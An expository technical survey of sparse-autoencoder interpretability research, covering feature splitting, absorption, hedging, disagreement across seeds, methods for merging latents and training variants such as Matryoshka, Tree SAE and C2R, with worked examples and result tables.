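In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished redundancy from degeneracy. They used "redundancy" narrowly, to mean that elements with the same structure perform the same function, and "degeneracy" to mean that elements with different structures do. Degenerate elements can also have different functions in other circumstances, so one may be able to replace another without being just a backup.

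| Finding | Classification |
|---|---|
| Identical neurons | Redundancy |
| Clones in a wide layer | Approximate redundancy |
| Name movers and backup name movers | Degeneracy |
| One attention layer contributing more after the loss of another | Probably degeneracy |
| Weaker suppression, or a change in normalisation | Neither |

Clones are nearly redundant because they are random samples of neurons from the same layer, and any large enough sample is sufficient. Their individual neurons still differ, so "same structure" means the same kind of component, not identical weights.

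Name movers and their backups are both attention heads, but they are in different places and respond differently to the same sentence. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups also move names on other text while the model is intact. Deleting the backups as spares might therefore worsen the model's performance on that text.

After a model loses its only representation of something, weaker suppression or a change in normalisation can preserve much of its output, even though nothing has taken over the lost function. A small drop after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a second representation exists.

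## Why sparse autoencoders split and absorb features

Unlike clones and backup heads, split latents can appear even when the network has only one representation of a feature. Much of the splitting comes from the training loss, which has no term for matching the network's own features.

### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of many widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. As the dictionaries grew, single latents split into families of narrower ones, as when the base64 latent split into three.

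A narrow dictionary has to cover all base64 text with one direction, which is a compromise between the activations for different kinds of character. A wider dictionary can have a direction for each kind, which lowers the reconstruction error without activating more latents. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report a similar case in GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 768 latents had one latent for days of the week, while a dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The general latent's direction was close to the average of the directions for individual days.

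This kind of splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because the pieces are easy to find and combine. In one SAE, *A is for Absorption* found one latent for words beginning with lower-case "l" and another for words beginning with capital "L". Using both latents instead of one raised the F1 score of a classifier for "starts with L" by about 0.08. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and its maximum is 1.) Whether one latent or two is more useful depends on whether the user cares about capitals.

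### The word that the "S" latent misses

Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* studies it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. In a layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 appeared to track whether a word starts with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe detected the S there and the model could name it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

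The researchers then ablated latents one at a time on "short" and measured how far the logit of the correct letter fell relative to the average logit of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The effect disappeared when they subtracted the part of latent 1085's direction along the "S" probe and ablated only the rest. The model's prediction that "short" starts with S therefore depended on that part of latent 1085.

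Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. The network thus seems to represent the S in "short" much as it represents the S in other words, and the exception arises in the autoencoder's dictionary. Comparing the two latents' activations wouldn't reveal the connection, because latent 6510 is inactive where latent 1085 adds the "S" direction. A monitor built on a latent for deception could have similar gaps, and nobody would know where they were without labelled examples.

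### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is "is the word short", so the child never occurs without the parent. Suppose also that their directions, p and c, are perpendicular unit vectors, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then p when the parent occurs alone, p + c when both occur, and 0 when neither does.

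A faithful dictionary has a parent latent with direction p and a child latent with direction c. An absorbing dictionary keeps the parent latent but gives the child latent the direction (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps its length at one.

| Input | Probability | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | Parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | Child latent at √2 |
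| Neither | 0.6 | None | None |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. When both features occur, for example, the absorbing dictionary gives √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c. The average costs are:

- Faithful: L0 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and L1 is also 0.5.
- Absorbing: L0 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, and L1 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.44.

The absorbing dictionary therefore has a lower loss for any positive sparsity penalty. *A is for Absorption* proves a version of this result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, in which case L1 falls to 0.4.

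Training can reach the absorbing dictionary gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder of the parent latent reads along p − δc, so when both features occur, the parent latent's activation is only 1 − δ. The child latent makes up the difference by writing along c + δp. With that direction scaled to length one, the L1 cost of an input with both features is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

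This is 2 at δ = 0, about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and about 1.41 at δ = 1. Because it decreases steadily as δ increases, a gradient-based method moves towards full absorption. L0 provides no gradient along the way, since it stays at 0.5 until the parent latent's activation reaches zero.

The parent latent's decoder direction stays p throughout, and only its encoder changes. The latent would therefore match the parent feature perfectly by decoder similarity, even though it fails to activate on a quarter of that feature's occurrences.

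*A is for Absorption* confirmed the derivation with SAEs trained on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. In one experiment, the researchers varied the parent feature's strength, so a child latent with a fixed mixture of the two directions could no longer fit every input. The parent latent then activated weakly (at 0.22) when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another experiment, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's activation fell to 0.67 on inputs with both features. Absorption also occurred in a type of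 top-k SAE, which has no L1 penalty. In such an SAE, combining two features in one latent frees another of the k active latents to reconstruct something else.

### Measuring absorption

To find out how common absorption is, *A is for Absorption* uses the first-letter task again, because a word's first letter is never in doubt. The metric has four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the latent that best predicts it, and add another only if this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for ordinary splits such as "l" and "L".
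2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. On each of those words, estimate the effect of ablating every latent. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

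The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents, but changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

The metric probably underestimates absorption, since it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

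### Splits with no finer structure

An SAE can split a feature even where the network has no matching division. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied the task about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. The name that the model should supply comes either first or second in the opening clause, so its position is a binary attribute. For binary attributes, SAEs trained on such sentences tended to learn many more than two latents, without a clear interpretation. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting, and reproduced it in toy models where the features that generated the data had no finer structure.

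A meaningless split can lower the loss. Suppose that whenever a feature is present, the activation is (5, u), where u is noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, with no gap between positive and negative values. A single latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct the 5 but not the noise, so its mean squared error is 1/3. Two latents that point towards (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), one active when u is positive and the other when it is negative, reduce the error to about 1/12. One latent is active per input either way, and L1 rises only from 5 to about 5.02. Unless the sparsity penalty is very large, the split dictionary has the lower loss. More latents would reduce the error further, each covering an arbitrary range of u.

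Makelov and colleagues also found a problem they call occlusion. When two attributes relevant to the task differ even slightly in magnitude, an SAE tends to learn latents only for the larger one. The same dictionary can therefore have too many latents for one attribute and none for another.

### Stitching dictionaries together

If a wider SAE only split the latents of a narrower one, its extra latents would contain no new information. Bussmann and Leask tested this by stitching, which means moving latents from one SAE into another and measuring the reconstruction error. They took an SAE with 1,536 latents and added each of its latents, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Each latent's highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE gave a good indication of the result:

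| Highest decoder similarity | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

Adding a similar latent usually raises the error because the smaller SAE already makes that contribution, and adding it again overshoots. Dissimilar latents usually supply something the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the larger SAE had a latent for "make sure", and the closest match in the smaller SAE was a latent for words like "suggest", with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Adding all 657 dissimilar latents reduced the error by almost 10%.

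Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They applied the method to eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two from Gemma Scope. They call the dissimilar latents "novel" and the similar ones "reconstruction latents". Larger dictionaries kept adding novel latents, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

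Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to a smaller SAE, but they can replace the latents they resemble. Leask and colleagues linked every pair whose similarity was above the threshold, and swapped each linked group as a whole. On average, the swaps lowered both the error and the number of active latents. In some groups, one latent had become two more specific ones, as in ordinary splitting. In others, a latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller SAE, which suggests that it combined them, as the "blue square" latent did in the earlier example.

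The boundary between the two kinds of latent is not sharp. In the table, about a third of the latents above the threshold still reduced the error, and Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs.

### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which learns to reconstruct the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used an average of about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE trained on GPT-2.

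The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these, because an "Einstein" latent that had absorbed "starts with E" would contain that direction. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less sensibly, Californian cities.

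The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of one latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

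This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations. It doesn't establish that the meta-latents are the basic parts, since a meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder and tends to combine or split directions too. The decomposition also explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions.

### Different seeds, different latents

The remaining property of a canonical list is uniqueness. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* tested it by training top-k SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. The researchers then matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent, each with a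 cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding SAEs trained from other seeds only slowly increased the share of latents with a partner. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

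The researchers suggest that seeds disagree because the loss has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, since agreement between seeds rose with longer training and with fewer active latents, both of which tend to increase absorption.

These percentages may not generalise to other SAEs. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% agreement for smaller L1 SAEs. The method also compares latents one at a time, so it can miss matches between groups of latents that serve the same function. When the percentage is low, the individual latents differ, but the dictionaries may still contain the same information.

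### Adding an adjective

The set of latents active on a word can also change more than the word's meaning does. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and recording which latents were active on the noun.

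Between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents typically became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. But in a toy model with known features, a sufficiently wide SAE mostly kept the old latents when a new feature appeared, as expected.

Absorption could explain some of the losses if, for example, a latent for yellow tools had replaced a general one. But Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, so absorption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many of the lost latents came close to activating. For around 80% of those that had been active at an earlier layer, the input to the activation function on the noun was close to zero rather than strongly negative.

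Some of the change may come from the network itself. By the time it processes "shovel", attention can already have brought in information about "yellow", and the network may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel in general. Bolik and colleagues consider it unsettled whether such effects come from the model or the SAE.

### One correct list, or none

One possible reading of this evidence is that a network has no single correct list of features. Dictionaries trained with different seeds or widths can reconstruct the same activations using different latents, and the latents differ more between seeds as dictionaries get larger. If there were a single correct list, one might expect larger dictionaries to converge on it.

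The days of the week suggest that there might be no uniquely correct number of features. The same activations contain a direction for each day and an average direction for all of them. A later layer could use the average to recognise that a word names a day, and the individual directions to work out which day comes next, so neither "one feature" nor "seven features" is the only correct count. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, where they treat a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, the inputs that activate a latent are also a concept, whether or not people have a word for it, so a latent for "starts with S but isn't 'short'" looks like an error only when judged against human vocabulary.

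The opposing view is that the network has a correct list of features and the SAE objective fails to recover it. The best argument for this comes from the toy models. Four known features generated the data, so a correct list existed, but the SAE learned a different list because that one gave a lower loss. Disagreement between dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that no correct list exists, because imperfect training would make them disagree even if one did.

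Evidence also comes from real networks. In the "short" experiment, the direction that carries the letter S in other words also affected the model's answer for "short", so the exception does not match how the network works. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary for the John and Mary task from labels for the two names and their order. It gave more precise control over the model than the SAEs did, so a better decomposition was available. Bricken and colleagues found mostly similar features when they compared SAEs for different language models, but took no position on whether features are real parts of a model or only a convenient description.

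The toy models show that a correct list of features can exist even when dictionaries are unstable, but they don't provide such a list for real networks. The evidence from real networks covers a few properties that people chose in advance, such as first letters and names. A network could have definite features for those properties while the rest of its activations can be divided in many equally good ways. Higher scores on standard benchmarks also won't settle whether real networks have a correct list. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

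### Testing a split on the network

Individual splits are easier to settle than the general debate. A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post proposed a simple check, counting how often the pieces are active together. Pieces that rarely are may be alternatives, like days of the week, while pieces that usually appear in mixtures may be coordinates of one space, as red, green and blue are for colour. But the sparsity penalty itself discourages latents from being active together, so the count mainly reflects the dictionary.

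A better test would check whether later layers use the difference between the latents produced by a split. If a latent has split into two, with directions d₁ and d₂, one can take an input where the d₁ latent is active with strength h and replace hd₁ with hd₂, which changes the activation by h(d₂ − d₁). One can then compare the effect on the output with that of random changes of the same size.

If d₁ and d₂ are equal, the swap does nothing, and the split exists only in the dictionary. If they differ but the output barely changes on a wide range of tasks, the network probably makes little use of the difference. This is likely for many of the latents that over-split a binary attribute. If the output changes in a way that fits the second latent, the network distinguishes the two. For instance, replacing Monday's direction with Tuesday's should change the model's answer about which day comes next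 from Tuesday to Wednesday, but should not change its answer about whether the word names a day. Together, these results would mean that the network uses both what the days share and what separates them.

To test for absorption, an experimenter can use a probe to find the parent feature's direction, then remove that direction on inputs where the parent latent is active and on inputs where it is inactive. If the model loses the same ability in both cases, it uses one general feature, and the parent latent's failure to activate on some inputs is a flaw in the dictionary.

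If the swap doesn't change the output, later components may have compensated for it. Holding those components at their original values, as in the experiments on backup heads, helps rule this out. The swap also tests only the outputs that the experimenter measures. For example, two base64 latents might be interchangeable when a model names the encoding but not when it decodes the text.

Repeating the swap test across whole dictionaries would also give evidence on whether a network has one correct list of features. If better training objectives produced the same list from every seed, and the network used every distinction on it, there would be a good case that it does. If many different lists passed the test equally well, the choice between them would depend on the task.

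## Merging split latents, and merging too much

If a network doesn't use the difference between two latents, a single latent should be able to replace both. The decoder side of the merge is simple algebra, but a single unit often can't handle the encoder side.

### Adding activations

Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction d. Their joint contribution to the reconstruction is

h₁(x)d + h₂(x)d = (h₁(x) + h₂(x))d

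A single latent with direction d and activation h₁ + h₂ therefore makes the same contribution on every input. If the reconstruction replaces the network's own activation, later layers receive only the total, so they can't respond to which latent was active.

The pieces of a real split usually point in slightly different directions. Suppose the merged latent points halfway between two pieces and only one of them is active. Even with the best possible activation, the merged latent fails to reconstruct a fraction (1 − cos)/2 of the squared length of that piece's contribution, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two pieces. This fraction is 5% at a similarity of 0.9 and 15% at 0.7.

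The encoder is a bigger obstacle. In a standard SAE, each latent's activation is the ReLU of a weighted sum plus a constant. Take an activation space with one dimension, x, and two latents with the same direction:

h₁(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂(x) = ReLU(−x − 1)

Their sum is 2 at x = 3, 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = −3. No single unit ReLU(wx + b) can compute this. To be active at both 3 and −3, it would need 3w + b > 0 and −3w + b > 0. Adding these inequalities gives 2b > 0, so the unit would also be active at 0, where the sum is 0. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a unit that is active at two points is active everywhere on the line segment between them.

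It is therefore easier to merge two latents in a description than in the SAE itself. To describe them as one, a researcher can keep both encoders, add their outputs and give the total one label. Replacing them with one latent requires a single encoder unit whose output matches the sum, at least on the inputs that matter. The match is exact if one latent's encoder weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's, as with the neurons that merge exactly.

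### Supernodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of the latents that contributed to a model's output on one prompt, with arrows showing how they influenced one another. Researchers at Anthropic published such graphs in 2025. A graph can contain hundreds of latents, so the researchers manually grouped those with similar meanings into "supernodes", as Cao and colleagues describe. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode might hold the latents related to Texas.

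A supernode merges latents only in the description. Its members keep their own encoders and directions and can be in different layers. The graph becomes readable, but it no longer shows whether two members of the Texas group affect different later latents.

Attempts to automate this grouping have had to specify which differences to keep. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group latents according to written rules. Latents for a concept such as "Austin" stay separate from latents that make the model output "Austin", and both stay separate from latents that suppress the word. Latents only weakly related to the prompt or the output remain ungrouped.

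*ADAG* (2026) uses a formula for a similar purpose. It compares two latents by what drives them and by what they contribute to the output, sets any negative similarity to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.8, the combined score is 0. An ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45, which might be enough to group two latents with opposite effects.

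Cao and colleagues group latents by the same optimal transport distance they use for matching. For grouping, however, they represent each token by its activations at all layers, joined into one vector, instead of its activations at one common layer. A clustering algorithm then compresses a circuit of 50 latents into 5 supernodes, or a circuit of 200 into 20.

To test the groups, they showed a language model half of a sample of a supernode's members and asked it to describe the supernode. They then asked it to pick out the other half from a mixture with an equal number of outsiders. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

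| Circuit | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 50 latents | 60% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 200 latents | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-2 small, 50 latents | 69% | 69% |
| GPT-2 small, 200 latents | 74% | 72% |

The compression therefore preserved a theme that another model could often recognise, though only modestly better than chance on Gemma. The test doesn't measure whether a group's members have the same effect on later layers, or whether the compressed circuit would still produce the answer.

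Groups that span many layers are also likely to be less reliable. When Cao and colleagues matched single latents between layers of GPT-2, a language model rated 68% of the matches between two neighbouring layers as similar, but only 17% of those between the first and last layers. They also prove that a latent's group assignment is stable if its closest group is closer than the second closest by a large enough margin, and they suggest leaving borderline latents ungrouped.

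*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. It swaps labelled supernodes while the model runs and compares the results with those for matched random groups. This can show that a group matters more than a random one, but not that it is better than another sensible grouping. All the prompts were two-step factual questions, like the one about Dallas, and the experiments used a single model.

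### Preventing splits during training

Instead of repairing a dictionary afterwards, researchers can change the training loss so that it favours splitting and absorption less.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, one inside another. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, each one has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. The loss is a sum over the dictionary sizes m:

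loss = Σₘ ( ‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ )

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. A parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on 10%. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent. If that latent is active when both features occur, the inner reconstruction misses only the child's direction, so its squared error is 1. If the child latent has absorbed the parent's contribution, the parent latent is inactive and the inner reconstruction misses both directions, so the squared error is 2.

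Absorption therefore adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the average inner error. It still lowers the total L1 penalty across the two dictionaries by about 0.16λ, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss when λ is below about 0.6.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent can have a parent, and a child's activation counts only when its parent is active:

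child's final activation = child's activation if the parent's is above 0, otherwise 0

A parent latent must therefore be active wherever its child is, but even a tiny activation meets this condition. In one example, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" was weakly active wherever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, although the two have no meaningful connection.

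Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore also require the parent's and the child's decoder directions to both align with the direction of a linear probe trained to detect the child's activations. They include the reconstruction error after each level of the tree in the training loss to encourage this alignment.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than a top-k SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately than either. Their main drawback is that more latents stay permanently inactive, because the rigid structure prevents a child latent from learning if its parent is rarely active.

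Neither method removes the narrow latents. A dictionary can still have latents for Monday and Tuesday, but the training encourages it to have a reliable latent for days of the week as well.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that discourages the split itself. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and add

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations on a batch of inputs, ‖Zᵢ‖ is the length of that list as a vector, and ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

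Suppose a feature has strength 3 on one input and 4 on another. One latent that covers both has activations (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Two latents that cover one input each have lengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The L1 penalty is 7 in both cases, so only the new penalty can discourage the split. The factor ρ² keeps unrelated latents from merging, because it is 0.81 at a cosine similarity of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.1.

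Training can also lower this penalty by rotating the two directions away from each other, which reduces ρ without merging anything. A drop in the similarity between latents is therefore not independent evidence that C2R has put split concepts back together.

Jin and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE, each with 65,536 latents, on Gemma-2-2B. The baseline is a batch top-k SAE, which shares its allowance of active latents across a batch of inputs. OrtSAE is an earlier method that pushes similar decoder directions apart. The figures are averages over five training runs:

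| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents needed per first letter | Output preserved (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch top-k | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

There is good evidence that C2R and the Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption. C2R cut it by about two thirds without making reconstruction worse, and the Matryoshka SAE cut it by more but made reconstruction slightly worse. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of the measurements, so much of C2R's benefit may come from pushing directions apart, as OrtSAE does.

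The evidence on splitting is weaker. All four SAEs needed only slightly more than one latent per letter, and the confidence intervals for C2R and the baseline overlap. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, all four had the same splitting score.

Jin and colleagues also tested the penalty without its ρ² factor, which made it merge too much. Absorption fell slightly further, to 0.052, but the output score dropped from 0.963 to 0.844. This dictionary also scored highest of all variants on how well short explanations predicted its latents' activations. A dictionary can therefore have a low absorption rate and clear explanations even when it has lost much of the information the network needs.

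### Feature hedging

A dictionary can also merge features because it has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that if two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent tends to take on part of the other feature's direction. They call this feature hedging.

The parent and child from the previous example show why reconstruction error rewards it. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, which points at an angle θ from the parent's direction towards the child's. With the best possible activation, its average squared error is

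0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the latent represents the parent alone, and the error is 0.10. The minimum is at about 17 degrees:

| Input | Probability | Error of pure parent latent | Error at 17 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so training introduces a small error on the common input to reduce a large one on the rarer input. Some tilt always lowers the error in this example because, for a small angle, the added error on the parent alone grows with the square of the angle, while the error on the combined input falls in proportion to the angle.

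In Chanin and colleagues' version of this experiment, a stronger sparsity penalty didn't solve the problem. The child occurs only with the parent, so tilting the latent towards the child doesn't make it active more often. When the features were correlated but could also occur apart, a strong enough penalty did prevent hedging. When one feature made the other less likely, the latent took on a negative amount of the feature that had no latent of its own. With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated features, as long as neither was the parent of the other.

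To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions moved along those of the new latents, compared with random directions. If the old decoder directions had included parts of features that now had their own latents, they should lose those parts. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

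On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents. It fell as SAEs became wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one SAE with 8,192 latents, a single added latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to stylesheets. Before the addition, the old latent had apparently represented a mixture of the two.

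Making a dictionary narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same problem because their inner dictionaries are narrow. In the example with one inner latent, the inner dictionary's error is lowest when that latent tilts towards the child feature, even though the full dictionary has room for both features.

Chanin and colleagues address this by giving each inner dictionary its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds part of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so with the right weight the two errors roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each step inwards improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs, though one measure of concept removal was better at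 higher weights. A single weight can't balance the errors for every latent, because the best value depends on how often the features occur together.

### When a merge is defensible

A claim that two latents can be merged needs to specify a purpose and an input distribution. One can then test it by replacing the two latents with one on inputs from that distribution and checking whether a chosen output changes by more than a stated limit. The purpose determines which output to measure and how much change is acceptable.

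*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives a good test case. An SAE may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour.

Suppose the comma latent has direction (0.8, 0.6) and the question-mark latent has direction (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate represents punctuation, and the second represents whether the sentence continues. A merged latent could have direction (1, 0) and an activation equal to 0.8 times the sum of the two original activations. This merge preserves the first coordinate exactly and sets the second to zero.

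The merge is defensible for a monitor that only has to detect either mark, because the sum of the activations is above zero exactly when at least one of the latents is active. It would also be defensible in an explanation of how the model answers "Is this a punctuation mark?", if later layers use only the first coordinate for that answer.

The merge should fail for next-word prediction on ordinary English text. The word after a question mark usually starts with a capital letter, and the word after a comma usually doesn't. If the model uses the second coordinate to predict this, merging removes information the model needs. An experimenter could check this by substituting the merged latent and measuring the model's probability of a capital letter after each mark.

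The choice of test inputs can hide this failure. On text without question marks, a merged latent with the comma latent's direction and activation would pass every test, because the question-mark latent would never be active. The test inputs therefore need to include both marks, in the situations where the merged latent will be used.

Averages can also hide the effect of a merge, because a latent's effect is often concentrated on relatively few tokens. Martin-Linares and Ling therefore rank latents by the 99th percentile, across tokens, of their estimated effect on the next-token loss. A test of a merge should examine the tokens where the two latents are most active, and report the largest changes as well as the average.

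Causal similarity can't replace this test, because two latents that are rarely active together score close to zero regardless. The experimenter has to merge the latents and measure the result.

The two latents can be linked instead of merged if the general category is useful for one purpose and the distinction for another. In a Tree SAE, for example, a punctuation latent could be the parent of both. A monitor could then read the parent, while the children would preserve the information the model needs to predict a capital letter.

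## One concept under different words, languages and media

The same concept can appear in a network's input in many forms. A word may or may not start with a capital letter, and a dog may be mentioned in an English or French sentence or shown in a photograph. If a network learns to represent these forms in the same way, it is because doing so lowers the training loss.

### Tokens with an exact twin

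A language model receives each token as an index number and looks up a vector for it, the token's embedding. The index doesn't encode spelling, so the model has to learn from its training text that two tokens are forms of one word. *SPARSEUP* (2026), which is about search engines, gives the example of a word with four vocabulary entries: "paris" and "Paris", each with and without a leading space.

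Near-duplicate tokens are common in language models' vocabularies. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that tokens that differ from another token only in a space, capital letters or a plural "s" made up 35% to 46% of the vocabularies of several large models. *Lost in Space* (2025) counted only pairs that differ in a space, and found that 22% to 32% of tokens in the Phi, Llama and Qwen vocabularies belonged to such a pair, as did 40% in Gemma's.

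To measure how much duplication hurts a model's performance, Schäfer and colleagues gave every token in a vocabulary of 16,000 a duplicate. At each position in the training text, they picked one of the two versions at random, with equal probability. The versions were therefore interchangeable, so any drop in performance had to come from the model failing to apply what it learned about one version to the other.

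They trained small GPT-style models on 1.2 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They added the twins' probabilities so the model wasn't penalized for failing to predict the coin flip.

| Vocabulary | Share of training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 21.9 |
| Original | 85% | 22.6 |
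| Original | 50% | 25.3 |
| Every token duplicated | 100% | 22.7 |

Each twin appeared in training only half as often as the original token, but the model did much better than one trained on half the data. It did about as well as a model trained on 85% of the data, so it would need about 17% more text to make up for the duplication. A model about three times as large showed the same pattern.

The embeddings of twin tokens had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity was higher for frequent tokens. Twins start with unrelated random vectors, but they appear in the same kinds of context, so training moves both vectors the same way. Rare twins receive few of these updates and stay further apart. When the researchers duplicated only half the vocabulary, the model's predictions worsened most for rare duplicated tokens.

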